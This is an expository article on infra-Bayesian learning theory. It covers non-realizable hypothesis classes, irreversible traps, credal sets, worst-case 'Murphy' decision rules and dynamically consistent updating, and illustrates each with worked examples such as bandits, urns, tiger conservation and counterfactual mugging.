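# Infra-Bayesian Learning in Environments with Irreversible Traps

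## What goes wrong when every hypothesis is false, or when a mistake cannot be undone?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents that cannot fully describe their world. The AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), which Appel signed as Diffractor. Each hypothesis describes the world only partially, and the agent plans for the worst world that fits the description.

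Infra-Bayesianism is part of a larger programme that seeks provable guarantees about how learning agents behave. Such guarantees exist for ordinary Bayesian agents, which assign probabilities to complete descriptions of the world, but they no longer hold when all the agent's descriptions are wrong or when the agent can make a mistake it can never repair. Kosoy and Appel built infra-Bayesianism for the case of wrong descriptions. Irreparable mistakes raise a different difficulty, which already arises in the ordinary Bayesian theory.

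### Learning in an unknown environment

In the ordinary theory of reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. At each time step $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ the agent takes an action, receives an observation and collects a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history is the record of actions and observations so far. An environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given the history and the agent's latest action. A policy is a rule that chooses the agent's next action based on the history, possibly at random. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every history, and therefore the expected reward.

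Gelb (2025), in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, describes a bird with three levers that release seeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, which the bird doesn't know. An environment like this, where the probability of each observation depends only on the action just taken, is called a bandit.

Since the agent may go on for ever, the theory discounts later rewards. The value of a policy is the expectation of

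$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ keeps the total between 0 and 1. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ cares mainly about the next hundred steps or so, and one with $\gamma = 0.999$ about the next thousand, so letting $\gamma$ tend to 1 amounts to giving the agent an ever longer horizon.

A policy's regret is how much lower its value is than that of the best policy for the same environment. If seeds are worth 1, a bird that always steps on the worst lever has a regret of $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$. A bird that tries all three levers, then mostly uses the one with the best record and checks the others more and more rarely, misses some seeds early on because it is exploring. As $\gamma$ tends to 1, the contribution of that early loss to its regret tends to 0.

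In the standard notion of successful learning, an agent starts with a hypothesis class, a set of environments it considers possible. The class is learnable if some family of policies, one for each $\gamma$, has regret tending to zero in every environment in the class. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, connects this definition with the everyday sense of "learn" by saying that an agent has learned which hypothesis is true when it acts as well as that hypothesis allows. The class of all bandits is learnable using roughly the bird's strategy.

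A Bayesian agent also has a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis, and it revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in. Its Bayesian regret is its average regret across the environments, weighted by the prior, and a policy that minimises this average is Bayes-optimal. Gelb proves that if a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every member a positive probability, the Bayes-optimal policies learn the class. This result helps the agent only if the class is learnable and contains the true environment, and either condition can fail while the other holds.

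### When the class omits the true environment

A setting is realizable if the true environment is in the agent's hypothesis class, and non-realizable if it isn't. In a realizable setting, a classical theorem on the "merging of opinions" guarantees that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, at least for the policy it follows. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, uses a coin example to show how much can change in a non-realizable setting.

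Her agent assumes that the flips are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias, and that all biases are equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives the next head a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the coin really has a fixed bias, this probability converges to it. If heads and tails strictly alternate, every hypothesis is false, but the damage is modest because the prediction converges to 1/2, which is the best that any hypothesis in the class can offer. Now suppose the flips come in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome it has just been seeing, but the next run is twice as long and contains only the other outcome, so its predictions swing back and forth for ever.

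Bad predictions aren't even needed for bad behaviour. Suppose that an agent has two actions, X and Y. X always earns 1 and Y always earns 0. At each step the agent also sees a bit, 0 or 1, which has no effect on its reward. Its hypothesis class contains all bandits and nothing else. Consider the following policy:

- Play Y as long as the bits so far read 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on.
- At the first departure from that pattern, switch to X and stay there.

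This looks perverse, but it has very low regret in every environment in the class. Say that action Y produces a 1 with probability $p$. The pattern then survives any given pair of steps with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4. So the policy plays Y during the first two steps at worst, during the next two with probability at most 1/4, during the two after that with probability at most 1/16, and so on. The expected number of steps wasted on Y is at most

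$$2\left(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\dots\right)=\tfrac83 ,$$

and each wasted step costs at most $1-\gamma$. The regret is therefore at most $\tfrac83(1-\gamma)$, which tends to zero as $\gamma$ tends to 1. By the definition above, this policy learns the class of all bandits.

An environment that emits 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, whatever the agent does, isn't a bandit, because the next bit depends on the time step. In this environment, the policy plays Y forever and earns nothing, while X would have earned 1 at every step. The policy's regret is 1, the largest possible.

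The agent can still fail when the sequence is slightly noisy, because the policy could have a looser trigger. It could play Y whenever the numbers of 0s and 1s among the first $n$ bits differ by at most $\sqrt n$ and at most $\sqrt n$ pairs of neighbouring bits are equal. No bandit is likely to satisfy both conditions for long. A richer class helps only a little. If we add environments with a finite number of internal states, one of them will produce the alternating sequence, so a policy that learns the larger class can no longer fail there. But it can fail on another regular sequence, such as the one with a 1 at exactly the positions not divisible by any square number above 1. Every finite-state environment gives that sequence a probability that vanishes in the long run, but a real environment might still produce it because it is regular.

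The example shows that low regret on every hypothesis does not imply sensible behaviour elsewhere, and a theory that guarantees only low regret on the class depends on that implication. This holds even if nobody would build such a policy and training never produces one. Bayes-optimality is a stricter criterion that does exclude this particular failure. A Bayes-optimal agent would never play Y here, because replacing Y with X after any history it thinks possible raises its expected reward. This argument no longer works if the observations also carry reward and some hypotheses let actions influence them, because the agent may then expect Y to increase its later reward.

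### Why a real agent's class must omit the truth

Appel and Kosoy argue, mainly on computational grounds, that an agent usually cannot avoid these problems by choosing a hypothesis class large enough to include the truth. An agent must be able to compute with its hypotheses, so none of them can perfectly describe an environment that takes more computation than the agent's learning algorithm does. The real world is such an environment, because it contains the agent itself and can contain other, more complex agents. Appel and Kosoy conclude that the realizable setting is usually only a toy model.

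The agent's own presence in the world can make all of its hypotheses false. In an interview with Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that the agent "is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space", because it must handle many hypotheses at once and so needs more computation than any one of them. She also described the problem as a paradox in which nobody can give an agent a reliable prediction of its next action, since the agent may read the prediction and do the opposite.

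Other agents create the same problem. If Alice tries to simulate Bob while Bob is simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. Kosoy's agenda mentions one attempted solution, by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein. They give agents "reflective oracles", hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. But there are many such oracles, and all the agents must share one, so someone would have to coordinate the agents' design in advance. Even AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that considers every computable environment, has this problem, because AIXI is itself uncomputable and its hypotheses therefore exclude worlds that contain another AIXI.

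A reader of Gelb's essay on Bayesianism questioned whether an agent must be able to simulate the truth to learn it. Suppose that an unknown function assigns a number to every graph, and that only two candidates are possible. One gives the size of the largest set of points all joined to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest set with no two points joined. Both are very hard to compute for large graphs. But the learner can ask for the value on a graph of $n$ points with every pair joined. If the answer is $n$, the first candidate is correct, and if it is 1, the second is. Learning is therefore trivial, even though neither hypothesis is feasible to evaluate. Kosoy grants the point but considers it mostly immaterial. She thinks such cases are rare outside contrived examples, and finds it extremely implausible that a class could be possible to specify, feasible to learn and still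 include an exact description of the universe. This is a judgement of plausibility, not a theorem, but a sceptic would have to produce such a class, and nobody seems close to doing so.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) takes the same view of agents in open-ended use, and warns that a Bayesian agent with a misspecified prior can become confidently wrong. Some guarantees survive misspecification if the environment is ergodic, which means roughly that it settles into a stationary pattern in the long run. Kosoy told Filan that this assumption is too strong for realistic cases, because physical systems settle when they reach thermodynamic equilibrium and everything interesting happens before then.

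### When a mistake is permanent

Suppose instead that the agent's class contains just two environments, and one of them is exactly right. In environment 1, taking action A at the first step leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and taking action B leads to 0 forever. In environment 2, the rewards are reversed. Later actions don't affect the rewards in either environment. The wrong first action is a trap because it permanently lowers the best long-run reward the agent can get.

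The agent has seen nothing before its first step, so any policy must choose A with the same probability $a$ in both environments. In environment 1 its value is $a$ and the best policy has value 1, so its regret is $1-a$. In environment 2 its regret is $a$. The two regrets add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin gives a regret of exactly 1/2 in both environments, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. This bound doesn't depend on the discount factor, so a longer horizon doesn't lower it and the class isn't learnable.

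A prior doesn't change this. If the agent gives environment 1 a probability of $q$, its Bayesian regret is

$$q(1-a)+(1-q)a .$$

This expression is linear in $a$, so its minimum is either $q$, at $a=0$, or $1-q$, at $a=1$. The Bayesian regret is therefore at least $\min(q, 1-q)$. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the Bayes-optimal agent chooses the action that is best in the likelier environment and still has an expected regret of 0.4, for every $\gamma$.

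In this example, the agent learns which environment it is in from a single reward, but only after it has made the one decision that required this knowledge. Bayes' rule then moves the probability of that environment to 1, and the agent's predictions are perfect from then on.

The class is unlearnable because the agent has to risk the trap to find out where it is. If the agent knew that it was in environment 1, it would play A and have no regret. Or suppose that a third action, C, earns nothing for one step, reveals the true environment, and leaves the choice between A and B open. An agent that starts with C loses one step's reward, for a regret of $1-\gamma$, so the class becomes learnable even though the traps are still there.

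Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk it. They point out that nearly all of learning theory avoids the problem by assumption, most often by supposing that the agent can recover from any error. Some theorists reset the agent periodically. Others assume that the environment is communicating, which means that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Regret bounds also reflect this assumption. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, quote a lower bound for Markov decision processes, the standard models in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. With $S$ states, $A$ actions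 and $T$ steps, total regret is at least of the order of $\sqrt{DSAT}$, where the diameter $D$ measures how long it takes to travel between the two states farthest apart. If there is no way back from some state, $D$ is infinite.

A subtler approach changes what counts as success. Asymptotic optimality requires the agent to end up doing as well as possible from wherever it then finds itself. Leike and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for Thompson sampling, a method in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The guarantee holds for any countable class of environments that contains the true one, even if some of them have traps. But to show that the agent's regret grows more slowly than time, they have to assume recoverability, which they call unavoidable. The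 two-environment example shows why this is needed. In environment 1, Thompson sampling picks the wrong action with probability $1-q$, and an agent that has done so still meets the asymptotic standard, since every policy is equally good in Hell.

Pursuing the weaker goal of asymptotic optimality isn't safe either. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) notes that agents designed for low regret in trap-free environments are known to fall into traps where traps exist, and argues that asymptotically optimal agents do too. Such an agent must eventually do as well as possible from its current situation, so it has to keep exploring, and that exploration leads it into a trap.

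That leaves Bayes-optimality, which is still well defined. The agent weighs the risks by its prior and chooses the policy with the best expected outcome. But this guarantees nothing about the environment the agent is actually in, and the policy is hard to compute. According to Kosoy's agenda, even approximating it is NP-hard once irreversible transitions are allowed, so no efficient general method is known or expected. This is true even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

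### Two separate problems

The examples show that each failure can occur without the other. In the alternating sequence, nothing is irreversible, and the agent could switch to X at any moment and earn the full reward from then on. It fails only because its designers had no reason, given its hypothesis class, to rule out a bad response to 0, 1, 0, 1. In the Heaven or Hell case, the class includes the truth and the agent identifies it after one step, so adding hypotheses would not help.

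Kosoy's agenda accordingly lists traps and non-realizability as distinct obstacles to proving guarantees. In her account, the difficulty with traps comes from how theorists define the usual guarantee, which no agent could have satisfied in the two-environment case. Non-realizability may instead be a fault in the agent's design. She adds that even if one "arbitrarily" assumed traps away, a satisfactory theory would still have to deal with non-realizable reinforcement learning, which theorists understand much less well than non-realizable prediction.

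She places a third obstacle between the two, which shows that even reversible mistakes can delay reward for a very long time. An agent faces a terminal that accepts a password of $n+1$ bits and resets after each wrong entry. The agent earns nothing until it gets in. No mistake is permanent, and the environment can be described in only about $n$ bits, yet a blind search takes about $2^n$ attempts on average. The class of all such terminals for a fixed $n$ is learnable in the limit, but for $n = 60$ the search takes so long that this guarantee has little practical use.

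In practice, traps and non-realizability often occur together, and Kosoy considers both especially acute when several agents interact. Each agent is usually too complex to be among the others' hypotheses. And if an agent's memory can't be erased, the first impression another agent makes on it is irreversible.

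## How does an infra-Bayesian agent represent ignorance and choose an action?

An infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities only where it has grounds for them. For everything else, it keeps a set of unweighted possibilities. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. The agent needs one rule for acting on this set and another for revising it as observations come in.

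### Credal sets

Suppose an agent knows only that an urn holds 100 balls, all red or black, and that at most 25 are red. A Bayesian agent would put a prior on the 26 possible counts of red balls. If it made them equally likely, it would assign a probability of 0.125 to drawing a red ball, and it would bet exactly as it would on an urn with a known one-in-eight chance of red. An infra-Bayesian agent records only that the probability of red lies between 0 and 0.25.

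That interval is a credal set, which means a closed and convex set of probability distributions. A closed set includes its boundary, here the values 0 and 0.25, so it has a worst member. A convex set includes every mixture of its members. If the agent had instead learned that the urn held either at most 25 red balls or at least 75, the possible probabilities would form two separate intervals, which together aren't convex. But someone might have tossed a fair coin to choose between an urn with 25 red balls and an urn with 75, which would make the overall probability of red 0.5. An agent with no opinion about where the urn came from can't exclude this, so it adds the probabilities between the two intervals. This never changes the value of a bet, because the expected reward is linear in the probability of red and is therefore lowest at one of the outer ends.

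The agent values a bet at its lowest expected reward across the credal set. In the urn with at most 25 red balls, a bet that pays 1 on black is worth 0.75, and a bet that pays 1 on red is worth 0. These values add up to 0.75. Under a single probability distribution they would add up to 1, and the difference of 0.25 is the width of the interval of possible probabilities of red.

The agent judges a bet by its worst expected reward, not its worst outcome. The worst outcome of the bet on black is a red ball and no reward. If the agent planned for that, every bet on this urn would look worthless. Instead, it plans for an urn with 25 red balls and calculates the expected reward from the odds in that urn.

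### Laws, Murphy and the worst-case rule

When an agent acts over many steps, the histories it can expect depend on what it does. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, or law, therefore assigns to each policy $\pi$ a credal set $\Lambda(\pi)$ of probability distributions over whole histories. The usual way to construct a law is to take a set of environments, find the distribution over histories that $\pi$ produces in each, and add all mixtures and limits of these distributions.

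Laws can express differences that a credal set for a single draw can't. Suppose the agent draws from the urn repeatedly, putting the ball back each time. Under one law, somebody filled the urn once with at most 25 red balls. Under another, somebody may change the mix before every draw, as long as there are never more than 25 red balls. Both laws allow the same probabilities for any single draw, but early draws are a guide to later ones only if the mix is fixed.

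Appel and Kosoy chose to use laws rather than sets of environments because such sets can differ in ways that no agent could notice. For example, suppose there are two actions and two observations, both labelled 0 and 1, and a set contains one environment that always returns 0 and another that always returns 1. Adding an environment that returns the agent's own action enlarges the set but leaves the law unchanged, because an agent that plays 0 sees what it would see in the always-0 environment, and an agent that plays 1 sees what it would see in the always-1 environment.

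The worst-case value of a policy under a law is

$$V_\Lambda(\pi)=\min_{P\in\Lambda(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_P[R] ,$$

where $R$ is the discounted total reward. An agent with a single law chooses the policy for which this value is highest. Appel and Kosoy describe the minimum as the choice of an adversary called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and picks the worst distribution that the law leaves open. Murphy is only a way of talking about the formula. If the true environment fits the law, the agent's expected reward is at least $V_\Lambda(\pi)$, and it will usually be higher, since the world has no special wish to harm the agent.

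Aryal and colleagues built a small agent that follows this rule and tested it on a two-armed bandit. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process picks new values for both probabilities at every step. The agent always pulls arm 2, because that guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, while arm 1 guarantees only 0.3. It does so even if arm 1 has given more reward every time, since the law allows the process to change as soon as the agent switches. A Bayesian agent certain of a wrong pair of probabilities did worse in its own worst case, but they acknowledge that one with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would also pull arm 2. The experiment therefore shows how much a Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, but doesn't show that every Bayesian agent does worse.

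Under this rule, if an agent knows nothing about an urn, a bet on red and a bet on black each have a worst-case value of 0. Splitting the stake evenly between the colours guarantees 0.5. Tossing a fair coin to choose a colour also guarantees an expected 0.5, but only if the ball doesn't depend on the toss. Appel and Kosoy avoid assuming this, because a real agent's random number generator could be biased, or another agent could read it. They therefore use deterministic policies and treat any coin as part of the environment, so the law has to specify how far the agent can trust it.

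### Models with credal sets of next states

Listing distributions over whole histories is impractical, so theorists build laws out of smaller pieces. An infra-Markov decision process is a Markov decision process in which each state and action determine a credal set of distributions over the next state instead of a single distribution. Gelb's *Crisp supra decision processes*, which uses the prefix "supra" because its model uses losses instead of rewards, gives the example of a population of Sumatran tigers that is either extant or locally extinct. Each year a conservation group can either manage the population by fighting poachers or do nothing. With management, the population has a 0.06 probability of dying out that year. Without it, the probability is between 0.08 and 0.20, depending on how well the subpopulations connect, which the group can't easily measure. Extinction is permanent, so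 the model contains a trap.

To see what the rule recommends, suppose that a year with tigers is worth 1, a year without them is worth 0, and management costs $c$ in each year the group pays for it. Take a discount factor of 0.9. If the group never intervenes, Murphy chooses an extinction probability of 0.20 every year, and the value is

$$\frac{0.1}{1-0.9\times 0.80}\approx 0.357 .$$

If it always manages the population, the value is

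$$\frac{0.1\,(1-c)}{1-0.9\times 0.94}\approx 0.649\,(1-c) .$$

The group should therefore pay for management as long as $c$ is below 0.45. A group that assumed the middle of the range, 0.14, would stop paying once $c$ reached about 0.32, and a group that assumed the most optimistic figure, 0.08, would stop at about 0.10. We can ignore more complicated policies because Appel and Kosoy proved that every infra-Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

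Although this calculation didn't require it, Murphy can choose a different probability each year and base it on everything that has happened so far. An environment can therefore fit the model without being a Markov process, and can be far more complicated than the model.

Such models also come from merging the states of a larger one. A detailed model of the tigers might include prey, habitat and poachers. If the group merges all the states in which tigers survive, only two states remain, and the credal set for "extant" contains the transition probabilities of all the merged states, along with their mixtures. Any value the coarse model guarantees also holds in the detailed one if the reward depends only on whether tigers survive and on what the group does. The group can therefore have a true hypothesis about a world it couldn't describe in detail.

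In an infra-POMDP, the infra-Bayesian version of a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent doesn't see the state. The model consists of:

- sets of states, actions and observations,
- a credal set of initial states,
- a credal set of next states for each state and action,
- a rule that gives the observation the agent receives in each state,
- a reward function.

Gelb proves that every infra-POMDP defines a law, and that every law generated by a set of environments comes from some infra-POMDP. To prove the second claim, she uses states that each consist of an environment and the history so far. The initial credal set leaves the choice of environment completely open, and each step adds an action and an observation to the history. Infra-POMDPs are therefore general enough for the theory, although this proof uses far too many states to compute with.

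### Probabilities over laws

An agent normally considers many laws, and it has an ordinary prior over them. If law $\Lambda_i$ has probability $\zeta_i$, the agent maximises

$$\sum_i \zeta_i\, V_{\Lambda_i}(\pi) .$$

The agent takes the minimum only within each law, then averages across laws. In the earlier interview with AXRP, Kosoy noted that the agent could equally well merge the laws into a single one by picking one distribution from each credal set, averaging them with the prior's weights, and collecting the results of all possible picks.

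An agent that has probabilities for its laws can act very differently from one that is Knightian about them too. In the discussion under Appel and Kosoy's introduction, a reader imagined an agent playing a bandit in a room that a meteor might hit at any moment. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.95 to a law under which the game runs normally, and 0.05 to a law under which anything at all can happen. Murphy can hold the agent to 0 under the second law whatever it does, so that law adds nothing to the sum for any policy, and the agent plays the bandit as if the meteor didn't exist. If the agent were Knightian about the two laws, it would value each policy at the smaller of its two values, which is always 0, so it would have no reason to play well.

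The reader answered that some actions, such as saying goodbye to one's family, keep their value even with a meteor on the way. Suppose a phone call loses the agent 0.01 in the normal game and guarantees it 0.1 if anything can happen. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about the laws makes the call, because this raises its minimum from 0 to 0.1, and it would do so even if the loss in the normal game were much larger. An agent with the prior compares an expected loss of $0.95\times 0.01=0.0095$ with an expected gain of $0.05\times 0.1=0.005$ and keeps playing. With the prior, extreme possibilities influence the agent only in proportion to their probability and to how much its actions can change them.

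It may seem inconsistent to weigh laws by probability and then assume the worst inside each law. One reader found this strange in a 2025 exchange prompted by Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. The agent uses laws because the truth lies outside its hypothesis space and it can't assign a probability distribution, so the reader asked what could justify a probability distribution over the laws.

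Kosoy replied that although the class doesn't contain the truth, it probably contains a coarse but still somewhat informative description of it, in the form of a law. She suggested imagining a prior that favours simple hypotheses but requires too much computation to use. Replacing each hypothesis with a manageable law that coarsens it, and giving that law the hypothesis's probability, produces a prior over laws.

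She also gave a justification in which the weights can express how much the designer cares about doing well under each law, rather than beliefs. Complex laws get less weight because they are harder to learn. If a policy's infra-Bayesian regret (its shortfall from the best worst-case value attainable under a law) averages 0.001 under the prior, its regret under a law with a weight of 0.05 is at most $0.001/0.05=0.02$. Designers who dislike priors can ask for a bound that holds equally for all laws, as Kosoy does in her own papers.

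The justification by weights seems the stronger of the two. A hypothesis has many coarsenings, and Kosoy's construction doesn't specify which to use, so the resulting probabilities depend partly on the designer's choice. But a bound of 0.02 holds regardless of where the weights came from.

### Why the worst case and not the average?

In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Filan asked what an agent would lose by averaging over its credal set. Kosoy answered that it would become a Bayesian agent, because an average of distributions is a single distribution. Its guarantees would then hold only if the world matched something in its prior, whereas an agent that plans for the worst case has guarantees as long as the true distribution is somewhere in the set. She added that for infinite sequences it isn't clear what averaging over the set would mean.

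Kosoy's example is a sequence of bits in which the agent understands only the even-numbered ones. She said that a wrong guess about the odd bits can also ruin a Bayesian agent's beliefs about the even bits. Some numbers show how. Suppose that every even bit is 0 and that nine in ten of the odd bits are 1. The agent has two hypotheses:

- A: even bits are always 0, and odd bits are fair coin flips.
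- B: even bits are 0 with probability 0.75, and odd bits are 1 with probability 0.9.

Hypothesis A is exactly right about the even bits, but B fits the odd bits so much better that after 100 typical pairs of bits, Bayes' rule has multiplied the odds in favour of B by about 3,000. As a result, the agent ends up giving a probability of 0.75 to an outcome that always happens.

A law can require the even bits to be 0 and leave the odd bits open, so an agent needn't guess about them. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) proves that for any countable list of such partial hypotheses, under mild technical conditions, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge to every true hypothesis on the list. This holds even if an adversary who sees the forecasts chooses everything the hypothesis leaves open. The proof treats the forecasts as prices in an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis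 has gamblers whose bets make money if it is true and the prices conflict with it. The prices are set so that the gamblers as a whole never profit. This limits what any one of them can win, so the prices must converge to any true hypothesis.

Kosoy favours assuming the worst case because it gives a guarantee. If an agent has learned a law and the world fits it, the agent's reward will be at least the worst-case value. A reader of the 2020 introduction suggested that assuming the best case might work just as well, but Kosoy objected that the best-case value is only an upper bound on the reward. She also raised the alternative of minimising the largest possible regret, and said it reduces to the worst-case rule if the hypotheses can depend on the reward function.

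Worst-case planning need not paralyse an agent. When one reader pointed out that nobody plans each day around the chance of a stroke in the next few seconds, Kosoy answered that the agent can have a law that limits the probability of a stroke, learn that this law holds, and plan accordingly. The same applies to the odd bits. An agent may have a broad law that leaves them open and a narrow law under which most of them are 1. Appel expects such an agent to place a small bet on the odd bits now and then, and to stop if it keeps losing. This does well if the narrow law holds and loses little if it doesn't. So the agent is pessimistic only about features of the world that none of its learnable laws describe. For those features it can still pass up a real advantage for ever, as Aryal and colleagues' agent does with an arm 1 that keeps giving more reward.

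### Updating without abandoning the plan

An agent could choose its whole policy at the start. If it instead recalculates along the way, its later choices should agree with the plan it initially judged best, a property called dynamic consistency. Bayesian agents have it automatically, but an agent with a credal set can lose it by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set.

Appel and Kosoy illustrate this with an agent that sees a fair coin land and then calls "heads" or "tails". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it earns 1 if its call matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 for either call if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for calling tails and 0 for calling heads. The agent has four deterministic policies.

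| Call if heads | Call if tails | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tails | tails | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| heads | tails | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| heads | heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| tails | heads | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to call tails every time. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule doesn't favour either environment, because both gave heads a probability of one half. Calling heads would then earn 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while calling tails would earn 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both calls now have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to stick to its plan.

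The agent has forgotten what it stood to earn if the coin had landed tails. Under its plan, that branch contributed $0.5\times 1=0.5$ to its expected reward in COPY and $0.5\times 0.5=0.25$ in REVERSE HEADS. With these amounts added back, calling heads is worth $0.5+0.5=1$ in COPY and $0.25+0=0.25$ in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.25. Calling tails is worth $0.5+0=0.5$ in COPY and $0.25+0.5=0.75$ in REVERSE HEADS. Its worst case is 0.5, which is higher, so the agent calls tails, as planned.

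The amounts carried forward depend on the plan. Suppose the agent had planned to call heads if the coin landed tails. The tails branch would have contributed 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After seeing heads, the agent would do better to call heads, with a worst case of 0.25, than to call tails, with a worst case of 0. The table gives the same values: 0.25 for calling heads every time and 0 for always calling the opposite of the coin.

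To store this information, the theory replaces each probability distribution with a pair $(m,b)$. The measure $m$ works like a probability distribution, except that its total needn't be 1. The offset $b$ is a number that holds the expected reward from branches that didn't occur. The pair gives a reward function $f$ the value $m(f)+b$, where $m(f)$ is the sum of $f$ over all histories weighted by $m$. When the agent observes an event $L$, it updates each pair by

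$$(m,b)\;\mapsto\;\bigl(m|_L,\; b+m(f\cdot 1_{\text{not }L})\bigr).$$

Here $m|_L$ keeps only the histories in which $L$ occurred, and the expected reward of the others moves into the offset. The agent then shifts and rescales the pairs together, so that a reward of 0 everywhere has a worst-case value of 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere has a worst-case value of 1. In the coin example, both measures keep a total of 0.5 after heads, and the offsets are 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Shifting and rescaling turns both totals into 1 and the offsets into 0.5 and 0. In effect, the agent has an extra 0.5 in COPY even if it earns nothing more there, so it should protect itself against REVERSE HEADS.

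The size of the measure matters when the distributions disagree about how likely the observation was. Suppose the first distribution gave it a probability of 0.5 and the second gave it 0.01, and the agent expected to earn 0.5 on average in the branches that didn't occur. If $x$ is what the agent expects to earn from here on, its total is $0.25+0.5x$ under the first distribution and $0.495+0.01x$ under the second. The second total stays between 0.495 and 0.505 whatever the agent does, so its choice depends almost entirely on the first. If the agent kept the measures but dropped the offsets, the totals would be $0.5x$ and $0.01x$, and the worst case would nearly always come from the second distribution, even though it had just predicted badly.

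Naive updating can also make an agent reverse its plan. One reader changed the example so that calling heads when the coin lands heads earns 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS. The best plan is still to call tails every time, but after the coin lands heads, the naive worst case is 0.1 for calling heads and 0 for calling tails, so the agent would switch to heads. The reader thought the agent should perhaps follow this new preference. Kosoy replied that one could equally ask why a Bayesian agent's beliefs today should be tied to its beliefs yesterday. She favors consistency because regret bounds apply to a policy as evaluated from the starting point, so an algorithm designed to satisfy them should keep evaluating policies from there. She allows for exceptions, such as when an agent has reason to trust its later reasoning more than its earlier reasoning.

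Naive updating would still be a problem if the agent had a private coin it could trust. In the original example, its best plan would then be to call tails after tails, and to call heads with probability 1/4 after heads. This plan guarantees 0.625 in both environments. Naive updating would lead the agent to call heads with probability 1/2 after heads, which guarantees only 0.5 when judged from the start.

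Kosoy told AXRP that counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment from decision theory, is a perfect example of the same conflict. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$100. On tails, it pays the agent \$10,000, but only if it has predicted that the agent would pay on heads. An agent that would pay expects to gain \$4,950, and an agent that would refuse expects nothing. But once the coin lands heads, an agent that forgets the tails branch considers only the \$100 loss. Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* expresses the problem as a law in which Murphy chooses the prediction. Any branch in which the agent contradicts the prediction counts as the full reward of 1, so Murphy never benefits from predicting wrongly. With the amounts rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, paying has a worst-case value of 0.5 and refusing about 0.01, so the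 infra-Bayesian agent pays.

To update consistently, an infra-Bayesian agent needs more than the prior and observation that Bayes' rule requires. It must also know its reward function and what it would have done in the branches that didn't occur. Its beliefs also become harder to interpret. A credal set amounts to the claim that the true distribution is in the set, but a set of measures with different sizes and offsets doesn't translate into such a claim. Kosoy suggests reading it as a fuzzy set, to which distributions can belong to different degrees, with a guaranteed reward that depends on the degree.

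If the agent has only one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every remaining option and the update reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues confirmed this in their program, where the infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents behaved identically on four ordinary bandits. They also kept the calculation small by storing and updating only the corners of the set, which works because the update maps straight lines to straight lines.

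### Where the ideas came from

Most of these ideas are older than infra-Bayesianism. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg used urns with an unknown mix of balls to question whether probabilities can always represent people's uncertainty. Isaac Levi represented states of belief by sets of probability functions in a 1980 book, and in 1991 Peter Walley published what became a standard theory of lower expectations. By then, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had given axioms for maxmin expected utility, the rule of choosing the option with the highest worst-case expected utility over a set of priors. Engineers apply the same idea in robust Markov decision processes, which allow a set of possible transition probabilities.

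Kosoy told AXRP that she had hardly read this literature when she had the idea. In her later AXRP interview, she acknowledged that even the update rule had a precedent. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule using rankings of policies instead of measures and offsets.

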